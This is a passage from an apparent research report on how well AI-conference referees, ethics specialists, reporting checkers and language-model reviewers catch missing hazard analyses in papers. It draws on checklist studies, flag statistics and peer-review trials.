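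ICML and ICLR have no checklist of this kind, so their referees don't have to interpret a "no" answer. ICML also tells referees to reward openness, but it lists "unaddressed ethical considerations" as an example of a problem that could lead to the lowest score. ACL requires authors to explain a "no" and accepts the answer if they do.

Referees risk little by overlooking a missing hazard analysis. NeurIPS may reject a referee's own papers for gross negligence, such as submitting placeholder reviews. ICLR (2025) announced similar penalties for very poor reviews that contain false claims or invented references. Neither policy covers a competent review that doesn't mention the missing analysis.

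### How close do the rules come to a hazard analysis?

ICML's *Research Ethics* comes closest to requiring hazard analysis. ICML expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify direct risks and to discuss them thoughtfully, including the reasons for their decisions. It strongly encourages, but does not require, authors to propose ways to reduce the risks. It also asks for a discussion of the risks in papers on applications with a direct connection to human rights, such as weapons.

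The NeurIPS Code of Ethics is firmer about mitigation than the checklist, under which authors "could" discuss it if there are negative impacts. Under the code, authors who find that their work could open security vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents should take concrete steps to recommend or implement protections.

| Part of a hazard analysis | Do the 2026 rules ask for it? |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Yes at NeurIPS, ICML and ACL, with the exceptions above; optional at ICLR |
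| Path to harm | Partly: NeurIPS wants authors to point out direct paths to harmful uses |
| Likelihood | No |
| Severity | No |
| Mitigation | Sometimes: expected for security risks and high-risk releases at NeurIPS, encouraged at ICML |
| Remaining risk | No |

An author could therefore follow all of these rules without estimating how likely or how bad the harm would be. USENIX Security is stricter in one respect, because it requires an ethics section.

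AI conferences have no counterpart to CONSORT, so a referee who asks how many criminals might use the agent is asking for more than the conference requires. The authors can reasonably reply that they have met the requirements, and referees may well expect that reply and not ask.

### What EMNLP authors answered in 2025

ACL's checklists were confidential until recently. ACL Rolling Review, which manages reviewing for ACL conferences, announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that it would publish the checklists of accepted papers. It started with the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP).

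In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 3,214 papers and their checklists. Of these, 1,809 were in the main track and 1,405 in Findings, a second track that tends to take narrower or less thoroughly tested work. They used software and a language model to extract 73,922 answers. They checked 2,911 extracted items by hand against the original documents and found three errors.

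Every author must answer the question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" In the main track, 53% did not answer "yes". The study counts 223 "no" answers that needed an explanation, which implies that most of the rest chose "N/A".

| Answer on risks, main track | Papers | What the authors had to add |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | About 850 (47%) | The section where they discuss risks |
| No | 223 (12%) | An explanation |
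| N/A | About 735 (41%) | Nothing |

Jinnath and Zhao are too harsh in describing the 53% as authors who dismiss the risks of their work, which they argue nobody should do. A paper that compares ways to parse medieval Latin might have no risks worth discussing, and "N/A" would then be the right answer. But "N/A" takes no effort, so an author with a dangerous method can choose it just as easily. NeurIPS does require a sentence or two for the same answer.

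Of the 223 main-track authors who answered "no" when asked whether their paper discusses risks, 17.1% (about 38 papers) left the explanation blank, the highest rate for any question. When asked whether they had included information on their use of AI assistants, 3.1% of those who answered "no" gave no explanation. Jinnath and Zhao interpret the blanks on the risk question as coming from authors who claim that their work has no risks, but a "no" means only that the paper doesn't discuss them. A referee can't tell from a blank explanation whether the authors considered misuse and found nothing or never considered it.

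Authors explained themselves poorly on other questions too. Across the main-track checklists, 2,074 "no" answers needed an explanation, and 45% of these had no explanation or one of at most ten words. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that word count is a rough guide to quality, because an explanation's length doesn't determine whether it is adequate. The overall rate in Findings was almost the same, although the explanations for "no" on risks were somewhat worse.

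### Can a referee trust a "yes"?

The 47% who answered "yes" had to name the section of the paper that discusses risks. Jinnath and Zhao found that some of them named a "Limitations" section that covered only technical weaknesses, not how the work might affect other people. They don't report how often this happened, but their dataset links each answer to the text it cites, so someone could measure it.

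A referee could find such a mismatch by reading the section, but the checklists often make this slow. In 132 of them, authors repeatedly cited the same few sections for different questions. The worst had more than 40 references to fewer than five sections. Jinnath and Zhao doubt that referees have time to check every reference.

Authors may also believe that "yes" is the safer answer. Jinnath and Zhao cite Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, who analyzed 10,405 submissions and found that papers with more "yes" answers on a reproducibility checklist were accepted more often. The reason may be that good papers meet more of the checklist's criteria. But some authors gave the same answer to every question, which suggests they weren't reading the questions.

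Some authors also filled in EMNLP's checklist carelessly. In 281 main-track checklists (15.5%), authors answered "no" to a general question, such as whether they had used or created any data or software, and then "yes" to a follow-up that made sense only if the first answer was "yes". The figure in the study's abstract is lower, at 6%. None of these contradictions involved the question on risks, but they are a reason not to treat a tick as evidence that authors thought about the question.

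### All of these papers passed review

EMNLP had accepted every paper in the study, so authors can evidently report on an official checklist that they haven't discussed risks and still get their paper published. ACL Rolling Review uses these checklists during review, which means the information was available before the decision.

The 38 or so blank explanations are the clearest sign of weak enforcement. Noticing an empty box beside a "no" takes no expertise, and a simple program could have returned the form to the authors. Checking trial registration in medicine was similarly easy, but ordinary referees rarely did it.

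The study is much weaker evidence about how often referees notice a missing hazard analysis. Jinnath and Zhao did not examine the reviews, so a referee may have asked for a discussion of risks and been ignored. Some authors may have added a discussion without updating the checklist, and Jinnath and Zhao could not track changes between the checklist and the final paper. As in the COBPeer study, rejected papers are absent from the data, which could make review look worse than it is.

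Nobody has judged which of the roughly 960 main-track papers without a "yes" needed a hazard analysis. If one in ten did, EMNLP published about 96 such papers in that track, or 5% of the total. Calculating a detection rate would also require knowing how many similar papers the referees caught.

A change at ICML could make such a count possible. From 2026, ICML publishes the original submission of each accepted paper alongside the final version, the reviews and the authors' replies. Researchers could select the papers submitted with the stock impact statement, ask specialists which ones needed more, and check whether any reviewer objected and whether the text changed. The count would still be incomplete, because authors can choose whether to make rejected submissions public, but it would measure the omission in AI papers directly.

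## How consistently do AI referees flag papers, and what happens next?

In the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, two committees reviewed each of 882 papers, and referees could tick a box to raise an ethics flag. The two committees mostly flagged different papers.

### Three papers in common

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) gives the counts, where A and B are the two committees assigned to each paper.

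| | B flagged | B did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| A did not flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

Both committees flagged the same three papers, about five times the 0.6 expected if they had flagged papers at random (23 × 22 / 882), so the flags were not purely random. The committees agreed on 95.6% of papers, but chance alone would have produced 95.0% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.11. In the same experiment, kappa was about 0.34 for decisions to accept a paper.

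The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many papers both committees missed. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If 10% of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about 10% of all the fish.

Here, the 23 papers A flagged correspond to the marked fish. B flagged 3 of them, or 13%. If B also found 13% of all the papers that deserved a flag, its 22 flags imply that there were about 169 such papers (23 × 22 / 3). Each committee would have found about one in seven of them, and together they would have found 42, or about one in four.

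This estimate depends heavily on the three shared papers. With a sample of 23, the 95% confidence interval for B's detection rate runs from about 3% to 34%.

### False flags and obvious cases

The calculation also assumes that every flag was correct, which is certainly wrong. Two ethics reviewers assessed 202 of the papers that referees flagged across the whole conference. Based on the percentages that Bengio and colleagues report, neither reviewer found an ethical issue in 35% of these papers, both found one in 39%, and they disagreed about the other 26%.

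False flags make referees look worse at detection than they are. When two committees flag papers by mistake, they usually flag different ones, which adds to the flags without adding to the overlap. If 35% of each committee's flags were false and the three shared ones were all real, the estimated number of papers that deserved a flag would fall from 169 to about 70, and each committee would have found about a fifth of them. If the disputed 26% were also false, the estimate would fall to about 26 papers, and each committee would have found about a third.

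The method also assumes that all the papers were equally easy to flag. As with two referees' criticisms, when the overlap consists mainly of obvious cases, the committees look better at detection than they are. For example, the 2021 counts could have come from 8 papers with a 50% chance of being flagged by each committee and 342 with about a 5% chance. Each committee would then have found about 6% of the 350 papers.

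Nobody knows which error was larger in 2021. About 14% is a reasonable middle estimate, but anything from about 5% to 35% is plausible.

The figure isn't specific to missing hazard analysis, because referees ticked the same box for many kinds of concern. They flagged 52 papers for inappropriate applications and impact, 51 for privacy and security, and 47 for research integrity, including plagiarism. A referee could also ask for a discussion of misuse in an ordinary review without ticking the box. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier estimates, from medical trials, that a panel has a 10% to 30% chance of catching the omission.

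### One referee, two specialists

Only 8 of the 9,122 submissions to NeurIPS 2021 received flags from more than one referee. Among the flagged papers, 97% received a flag from only one referee.

Referees on the same committee agreed even less often than the two committees did. When one referee flagged a paper, a colleague on the same committee also flagged it about 3% of the time, whereas committee B flagged 13% of the papers that committee A flagged. The difference may be due to chance, since the committees shared so few papers, or referees may not bother to tick the box when they see that a colleague already has.

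A flag from only one referee may have little influence on an area chair, especially if that referee likes the paper. Nishi and colleagues found at least one ICLR paper that got a 6 from the referee who stressed ethics and a 4 or 5 from each of the others, who had not flagged it. An area chair who looked only at the scores would have seen the referee who stressed ethics as the paper's strongest supporter.

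Specialists agreed with each other more often, though their task was easier because referees had already selected the papers. They agreed on whether there was an ethical issue in about 74% of cases (a kappa of about 0.5). They agreed less on whether the authors had acknowledged the issue, a question much closer to missing hazard analysis. In 35% of papers, one specialist said the authors had acknowledged it and the other said they hadn't, and kappa was only a little over 0.2.

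Part of this disagreement may come from the form. In at least 17% of the papers, neither specialist found an ethical issue, yet at least one indicated that the authors had not acknowledged any. Some specialists may have meant only that there was nothing to acknowledge. They also had little time. Bengio and colleagues say that without reading the whole paper, it was hard to judge whether authors had reflected properly, and that the references in the authors' checklists were not enough.

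### Papers that nobody flagged

Late in the 2021 review process, the programme chairs searched the submissions for terms linked to known problems. They found papers that used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and papers on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. Referees had flagged none of these. Bengio and colleagues do not say how many there were.

NeurIPS ran a similar search the next year and again found papers with clear ethical issues that referees had not flagged (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*). A keyword search is good at finding uses of a withdrawn dataset because the dataset has a name. It can also find papers on a sensitive topic, but someone still has to read them to see whether they discuss the danger. It finds only topics the organisers already worry about. For example, a search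 for "facial recognition" would have missed the paper on the vulnerability-finding agent.

The papers accepted that year also give a sense of how much referees could have missed. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) used software to search the accepted NeurIPS 2021 papers for discussions of societal impact. They found such discussions in 768 papers, about a third. They then read a dozen of the other 1,566 and found no discussions that the software had missed.

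Most of the 1,566 papers probably didn't need such a discussion. But if 5% did, NeurIPS accepted about 78 papers with a missing analysis, compared with about 42 that referees had flagged for any reason.

Including a discussion didn't guarantee much of a hazard analysis either. In a random sample of 231 impact statements, Liu and colleagues found that 14% mentioned malicious users, 11% proposed a way to reduce harm and 2% described one the authors had put into practice.

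### What a flag led to

Referees flagged 265 papers at NeurIPS 2021. The conference rejected one on ethical grounds and accepted eight on condition that the authors made specific changes. All eight eventually appeared. A separate track for datasets joined the process late. It had 10 flagged papers and rejected one, partly for ethical reasons.

In the main track, ethics review imposed a binding decision on 9 of 265 flagged papers (3.4%), or about one in a thousand of all submissions. The rate was low partly because the organisers wanted the reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive" and sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even if it had little chance of acceptance.

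The chairs made their only main-track rejection because the paper's authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due. Authors can usually add a few paragraphs about misuse in that time, so by this standard a missing hazard analysis would rarely lead to rejection, even if the specialists thought the omission was serious.

NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew flagged papers more often. This doesn't show that the flags hurt the papers' chances. Some referees flagged papers simply because they disliked them, for instance for presenting results poorly, and those papers would probably have done badly anyway.

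ICLR used conditional acceptance in 2023 with a similar result. According to ICLR, its programme chairs went through 190 flagged papers, the ethics committee discussed at least 20 in detail, and five received conditional acceptances. To save time, ICLR gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. It promised to review any lower-scoring paper that came up for acceptance, which is sensible for a conference that wants to check what it publishes. But ICLR could reject a weak and dangerous paper without specialist advice, and its authors could then submit it elsewhere.

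### What ethics reviewers ask for

Liu and colleagues also read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. Most of these papers had been accepted. The reviews of 215 rejected papers remained private, so the sample may be missing harsher requests.

| Request | Share of the 96 ethics reviews |
|---|---|
| Add material | 67% |
| Identify or discuss an ethical issue | 51% |
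| Do something towards reducing the harm | 27% |
| Remove material | 6% |

One review can contain several of these requests. Some requests to reduce harm were only requests for authors to describe how someone could reduce it.

Some of the specialists noticed missing discussions. One wrote that a paper "largely ignored the possible negative societal implications" although the call for papers had asked authors to consider them. Another told authors whose paper had no impact statement that they could add a discussion to the conclusion without changing much else. This second reviewer caught the omission, but the suggested discussion could fall far short of a hazard analysis.

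Other specialists excused a hazard because many papers shared it. One acknowledged that people could misuse a type of image generator, but did not think this should prevent acceptance, since the problem wasn't unique to that method. It seems unfair to single out one team for a danger that its whole field creates, but if every referee reasons this way, no paper in the field ever has to analyse the danger. A referee could avoid this by asking how much the new method adds to the existing risk.

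A reviewer of a paper on a privacy attack asked for more, writing that the authors should ideally have had a defence ready when they published the attack. Failing that, the reviewer wanted a fuller discussion of possible protections. Reviewers would ask much the same of the paper on the vulnerability-finding agent.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and every reply accepted at least some of the suggestions. However, Liu and colleagues point out that NeurIPS verified the changes before acceptance only when acceptance was conditional. For the other 34 or so flagged papers it accepted, NeurIPS relied on authors to make the changes they had agreed to.

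### Flag rates since 2021

Referees now flag a larger share of papers than they did in 2021.

| Conference | Submissions | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 1,100 | 5.6% |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from NeurIPS (2023), and the 2024 figures come from NeurIPS (2024). Luccioni and colleagues give a slightly higher total of 500 for 2022. The fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers, up from 377 the year before, but does not give the number of flagged papers. At ICLR, Nishi and colleagues counted 107 flagged papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. The number of submissions comes from ICLR (2026).

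A rising flag rate could mean that referees notice more problems, that more papers have problems, or that referees make more mistakes. It could also reflect a change in the rules. In 2026, ICLR treated undisclosed use of language models as a breach of its Code of Ethics and rejected papers with invented references, so some of the 1,100 flags may not concern harm to society.

A fall in the flag rate is ambiguous in the same way. NeurIPS referees flagged 25% of dataset papers in 2022 but only 11% in 2023, and the NeurIPS chairs took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but the rate would also have fallen if referees had become less attentive or had stopped flagging papers that were fine. Referees flagged many such papers in 2022. Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 50 of that year's 81 flagged dataset papers. In the main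 track, referees flagged 115 papers without choosing a type of concern, and the organisers found nothing wrong with 103 of them.

The flag category most relevant to missing hazard analysis is "inappropriate applications and impact". Referees flagged 52 main-track papers for this in 2021, 47 in 2022 and 76 in 2023, or 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.6% of main-track submissions. The 2022 figure may be a little low because many flags that year had no category. The overall flag rate went up over those three years, but there is no sign that referees raised this kind of concern at a higher rate.

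### When a missing section is not enough

The ACL conferences have instead had too many flags for the specialists to handle. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (2024), Alikhani and Prabhakaran told referees and action editors (whose job is similar to area chairs') how to avoid unnecessary flags. They write that a "huge majority" of flagged papers came with no justification, or with an entry such as "N/A" or "No ethical concerns". Many other flags were for a missing ethics section or an incomplete checklist.

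Alikhani and Prabhakaran say that a missing section does not justify a full ethics review, though a referee may need to mention it to the action editor. They advise referees to flag a paper only for a specific ethical issue that needs a closer look, and warn against flagging every paper on a sensitive topic or in a high-stakes field such as medicine.

This advice protects the specialists' time, and most papers without an ethics section are probably harmless. It is less helpful when a referee notices that a paper on hacking tools doesn't discuss danger but knows too little about security to describe what could go wrong, which is when a specialist would be most useful. The referee could still explain that the topic seems risky and ask for help, but a quick reading of the guidelines might discourage this.

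The instructions for the specialists are more favourable to hazard analysis. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* list failing to consider how an application could cause harm, and failing to discuss ways to reduce that harm, as examples of ethical issues. But they define a substantial issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. If most papers on a dangerous topic contain little about misuse, a specialist could decide that another such paper is within those norms.

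More of the flagged papers have gone on to specialists since the advice appeared, according to ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*.

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed by specialists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 14% |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 20% |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 59% |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 50% |

EACL is the conference of ACL's European chapter. The higher share suggests that referees learned to raise fewer pointless flags, although the ethics chairs may instead have changed how they chose papers for review. The table can't show whether referees also stopped flagging some papers that needed attention.

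ACL's specialists have been stricter than those at NeurIPS in 2021. At ACL 2025, 18% of the flagged papers were either conditionally accepted (36 papers) or listed as rejected on ethical grounds (10 papers). Some of these rejections may have been only recommendations, as four in the previous year's figures were. ACL authors get their reviews before deciding whether to commit a paper to a particular conference, and according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), only one of those four papers was ever committed.

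This system makes it easy for authors to take a criticised paper elsewhere. In 2024, specialists found serious issues in 26 papers. Authors committed only seven of these to ACL, which rejected four and accepted three. The report doesn't cover what happened to the other 19. Their authors may have fixed the problems, given up or submitted to another venue.

### What authors change after a rejection

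ICLR publishes all its submissions and reviews, so Nishi and colleagues could follow flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn. They started with 1,857 such papers and traced 446 later versions.

Authors changed their methods or procedures in 76 cases (17%). For example, they removed details that identified people, obtained consent, ran safety evaluations or restricted access to data. In most of these cases (57 of 76), they changed both methods and procedures.

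The full review histories of 25 papers suggest one reason the figure is so low. Authors often made partial concessions while referees could still raise their scores, then left the promised changes out of later versions. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to interviews about this, but only three agreed. One compared review to a "coin flip" and had rewritten the introduction and abstract while leaving the methods and results almost untouched. The interviews illustrate an attitude, but three are too few to show how common it is.

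The 17% figure could understate the effect of flags, because the study traced only 24% of the rejected and withdrawn papers. Authors may have abandoned some of the untraced projects because of the flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have. Heavily revised papers are also harder to match with their earlier versions, so the sample probably contains too many papers that stayed the same.

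Some of the flags may also have been false. If specialists would have found nothing wrong in 35% of the 446 papers, as at NeurIPS in 2021, then about 158 papers needed no change, and the 76 papers with real changes would make up 26% of the rest.

The figure could also overstate the effect of flags. The study has no comparison group of rejected papers without flags, and authors often improve their methods between submissions for other reasons. Some of the 76 teams might have run the same safety evaluations without a flag.

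The study also leaves out the papers that ICLR accepted. Judging by the counts, ICLR accepted about 641 of the 2,498 flagged submissions, or 26%. This is close to its overall 2026 acceptance rate of 27.4%, so a flag seems to have had little effect on a paper's chances. Some of the flagged papers that were accepted may have gained a good discussion of harms in response to the flag, but nobody has counted how many did.

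### Has anyone tested referees with the risks removed?

Nobody appears to have given conference referees papers with the discussion of risks removed, but a University of Washington course uses the idea to teach students.

In the University of Washington's *Ethics Review Assignment* (2025), students choose one of five published machine learning papers in which the instructors have hidden all discussion of ethical concerns. They review the paper as if those sections didn't exist, considering what harm the work could do and how its authors might reduce it. Their reviews are usually about 300 words, and they can later compare them with the official NeurIPS reviews.

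The exercise shows that preparing such papers is practical, but the students' results would not give a detection rate for ordinary review. Students are told to look for ethical problems, but a conference referee has to think of doing so while checking proofs and experiments. To measure what referees normally catch, researchers would have to send some referees the altered papers without mentioning ethics, and send others the originals to count false alarms.

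## Can checklists, training, specialists or language models raise detection?

To catch more missing hazard analyses, a conference could remind referees to look for them, train referees, or give the job to someone else. Medical journals have tested all three approaches in randomised trials. Reminders made almost no difference and training made little, but papers improved when one person had the specific job of checking them. More recently, researchers have tested language models as reviewers. The best now find most of the errors that researchers plant in papers, but they are worse at noticing what is missing.

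### Reminders and training

The cheapest remedy is to email referees a reminder of what to check. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested this in two randomised trials, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. The first covered reports of clinical trials at seven medical journals. For a random half of the manuscripts, the editorial office emailed referees a list of ten important items from the CONSORT reporting guideline that authors often report badly. The email briefly explained each item and asked referees to request anything missing. The other manuscripts went through ordinary review. The second trial did the same at *BMJ Open* for protocols, which set out how researchers plan to run a trial, using items from SPIRIT, the matching guideline for protocols.

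Neither authors nor referees knew about the experiment. Assessors who didn't know which manuscripts had reminders then counted how many of the ten items each published paper reported adequately.

| Type of paper | Papers analysed | Items reported, with reminder | Items reported, without | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial reports | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
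| Trial protocols | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* combines the two trials and estimates the gain at 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2 to 6. Even a gain of 6 points would be less than one extra item per paper. The protocols had room for improvement, since they reported fewer than half of the items adequately.

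Speich and colleagues raise the possibility that the reminded referees did ask for more but authors ignored them. But Ramirez and colleagues found that authors fixed about half of the items that referees queried, so a large rise in requests should have led to some detectable change in the published papers.

The email also arrived separately from the journals' usual instructions, so some referees may have overlooked it. A question on a review form is harder to miss. But Speich and colleagues describe another trial, by Jones and colleagues, that gave referees the originally registered outcome, so they only had to compare it with the paper. The published outcomes still didn't match the register any more often.

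The evidence on training is limited. A Cochrane review found ten trials, covering 722 referees and 491 manuscripts. Only the BMJ training trial, which found a small gain, measured how many errors referees detected. In the trials that rated the quality of reviews instead, training had little or no effect.

### Giving one person the job

Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, compared the effects of a reporting guideline and a statistical reviewer at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. Every manuscript went to two clinical referees. For some manuscripts, chosen at random, the journal also sent those referees the guideline, added a statistician, or did both. Two assessors who didn't know which group each manuscript was in scored 115 manuscripts before and after review on 36 aspects of reporting, giving each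 manuscript a total score between 36 and 180.

Sending the guideline raised the average improvement by 0.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 2.1), and adding a statistician raised it by 5.5 (4.3 to 6.7). A gain of 5.5 points is modest on such a long scale, equivalent to a little more than moving one aspect from the worst mark to the best. The statistician was also an extra referee, and no group received a third clinician instead, so some of the gain may have come from having another reader.

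The statisticians mostly improved the parts of papers within their expertise, such as the description of quantitative methods. Ten of the 36 aspects improved significantly, but the reporting of side effects, which applied to only 44 of the papers, was not one of them. A conference that appointed a specialist in the wrong subject might likewise get better papers without better hazard analyses.

In a 2011 trial at the same journal, the specialist's task was much closer to looking for a missing hazard analysis. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues had one senior statistician check manuscripts for missing guideline items and ask authors to supply them. The statistician spent a little over an hour on each manuscript and made an average of 13.5 requests. Overall quality improved in 43% of the 51 manuscripts assigned to this extra review, compared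 with 20% of the 41 assigned to ordinary review alone.

The trial's main outcome is less convincing. On a five-point scale, the extra review raised overall quality by 0.25 points, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.54, so the gain could be due to chance. Authors also followed requests from the extra review less closely than requests from ordinary referees. Cobo and colleagues think this is because some standards are hard to meet once a study is over. AI researchers could add a discussion of misuse at that stage, but they might not have time to run the safety tests that a good discussion needs.

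Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, narrowed the task further. A doctoral student who had worked on reporting guidelines for two years checked manuscripts at *BMJ Open* for only eight CONSORT items. The student wrote a list of precise requests, with examples of good reporting, and the editor sent it to authors with the ordinary reviews. The student spent an average of 87 minutes on each manuscript.

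| | Items reported before review (of 8) | Items reported after review |
|---|---|---|
| With the checker, 12 manuscripts | 4.35 | 7.01 |
| Ordinary review, 12 manuscripts | 4.85 | 5.68 |

By these averages, the checker's manuscripts gained 73% of the items they had lacked, and the others gained 26%. The trial was small and had a single checker, and the estimated benefit of 1.43 items could plausibly be anything from 0.31 to 2.58. The journal rejected three manuscripts in each group, so nobody revised them. Blanco and colleagues gave each one an assumed final score, which was higher for worse manuscripts because they considered rejecting a badly reported trial a success.

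Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) pooled earlier trials in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* and concluded that adding a statistician improves manuscripts and that checklists do not. One of their two checklist trials is the 2011 trial at *Medicina Clínica*, so their conclusion about checklists combines a guideline that busy referees could ignore with an hour of a statistician's work. It therefore does not necessarily contradict these results.

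### Why a checker does better than a reminder

Lack of time is the simplest explanation. A referee who receives an email still has to assess the whole paper, unpaid, and checking eight items properly took someone who knew them well almost an hour and a half. Speich and colleagues add that referees usually come from the same field as a paper's authors and may know no more than those authors about reporting guidelines.

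Responsibility probably matters too. When three referees all receive the same reminder, each can assume that another will deal with it. A lone checker can't assume that, and doesn't have to assess proofs or experiments as well. In a study by Chauvin and colleagues, even trained novices who had only this job caught far more gaps than ordinary reviewers did, but they also flagged almost every paper for its harms reporting. In software inspections, reviewers did better with a procedure for one class of fault than with a general checklist.

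A specific request may also be more effective. "Please specify who was blinded" is easier for an author to act on than a general complaint about unclear methods. For the vulnerability-finding agent, "please say whether you told the maintainers about these flaws before publishing" would be hard to answer with a vague paragraph.

*Trials*, a journal that publishes many protocols, has 18 reviewers and editors who routinely check them against SPIRIT. *The SPIRIT Checklist* (Qureshi, Gough and Loudon, 2022) reports that these checkers often find problems that other referees haven't mentioned. They often complain that authors give too little detail on how they will assess potential harms.

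The main obstacle is finding enough reviewers. *Statistical reviewing for a medical journal* (Bennett, Leary and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortage of statistical reviewers and cites a survey in which 36 of 107 journal editors rarely or never used one. At 87 minutes per paper, checking all 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 would have taken about 31,000 hours, or 49 hours for each of that year's 641 ethics reviewers. Checking only papers with an obvious route to harm would take far less time, but somebody would first have to pick them out.

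### How many errors do language models find?

Language models could do this checking in minutes for less than a dollar a paper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, caught 71 of them for about $0.30 per paper. The weakest of the 11 systems in Litvak's main comparison, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30.

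Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found almost the same top score in eight other fields, from econometrics to genomics. They inserted false claims, faulty reasoning, mathematical mistakes and experimental design errors into papers. GPT-5.5 caught 60% of them when it read the whole paper at once. It caught 72% inside OpenAIReview, a program that has the model check one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the rest.

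Models scored much lower a year earlier. *FLAWS* (2025) inserted errors that undermined a key claim into 713 versions of published papers. GPT-5 found 39% of them when it could name ten suspect passages per paper. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 real errors from 83 papers that their authors later corrected or retracted. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of these errors.

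Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, reused 29 of those real errors, all in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% in a single reading. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and has the model study each at length, found 90%. The rise from 21% somewhat exaggerates the progress, because Jayaram and colleagues graded more leniently and o3 had been much better at finding errors in equations than other errors. Given four attempts, o3 had found 63% of the equation and proof errors in the full collection.

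| Test | Errors | Best single system | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 planted, including deletions | GPT-5.5: 71% | Not measured; about 51 comments per paper |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted, in eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5: 72% | About 16 comments even on highly regarded papers |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real errors in equations and proofs | Google's tool: 90% | No count for this test |
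| *FLAWS* | 713 planted | GPT-5: 39% | Up to ten suspect passages per paper |
| Son and colleagues | 91 real | o3: 21% | About 94% of reported errors matched no known error |

These scores are well above the 25% to 34% of serious planted errors that the average medical referee reported. The papers and errors were different, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough that the best models are probably better than the average referee at this task.

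False alarms are the main weakness of language model reviewers. Nguyen and colleagues also released OpenAIReview to the public, and users liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them. The most common complaints were about false positives and trivial criticisms. If a model makes 16 comments on an excellent paper, an area chair can't treat one more, about a missing discussion of misuse, as a sign that something is wrong.

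*K2-Horizon* (2026) includes a benchmark of 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 known problems. GPT-6 Astra, a successor to GPT-5.5, reported about 15 problems per paper, while the other models tested reported between two and seven. The benchmark does not penalise extra reports, so a high score would not show that a model's reports are reliable.

### Models also miss what isn't there

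Litvak's test included seven errors that no system found, all of them deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of the researchers' advance plan and their statement that they had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked, but no system flagged the omissions. Litvak had turned to deletions because the models had found the original, simpler errors too easily.

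In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) isolated the problem with a much simpler task. They gave models a poem and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 74 on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. It scored above 99 when the researchers added lines that didn't belong instead of removing any. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for catching a single omission in a long paper.

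The researchers suggest that language models miss omissions because they relate pieces of text to each other through a mechanism called attention, and a gap contains no text to attend to. In support of this, scores rose by about 36% on average when the researchers put a marker wherever they had removed something. A conference could similarly require a heading for each part of a hazard analysis, so that a missing part would leave a visible gap under a heading such as "Likelihood".

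Later models have the same weakness. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied software that writes up medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one fault and used models as checkers to score both notes against a transcript of the consultation. Guessing would give the faulty note the lower score 50% of the time. Eight versions of the checker did so 79% to 94% of the time when the fault was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact.

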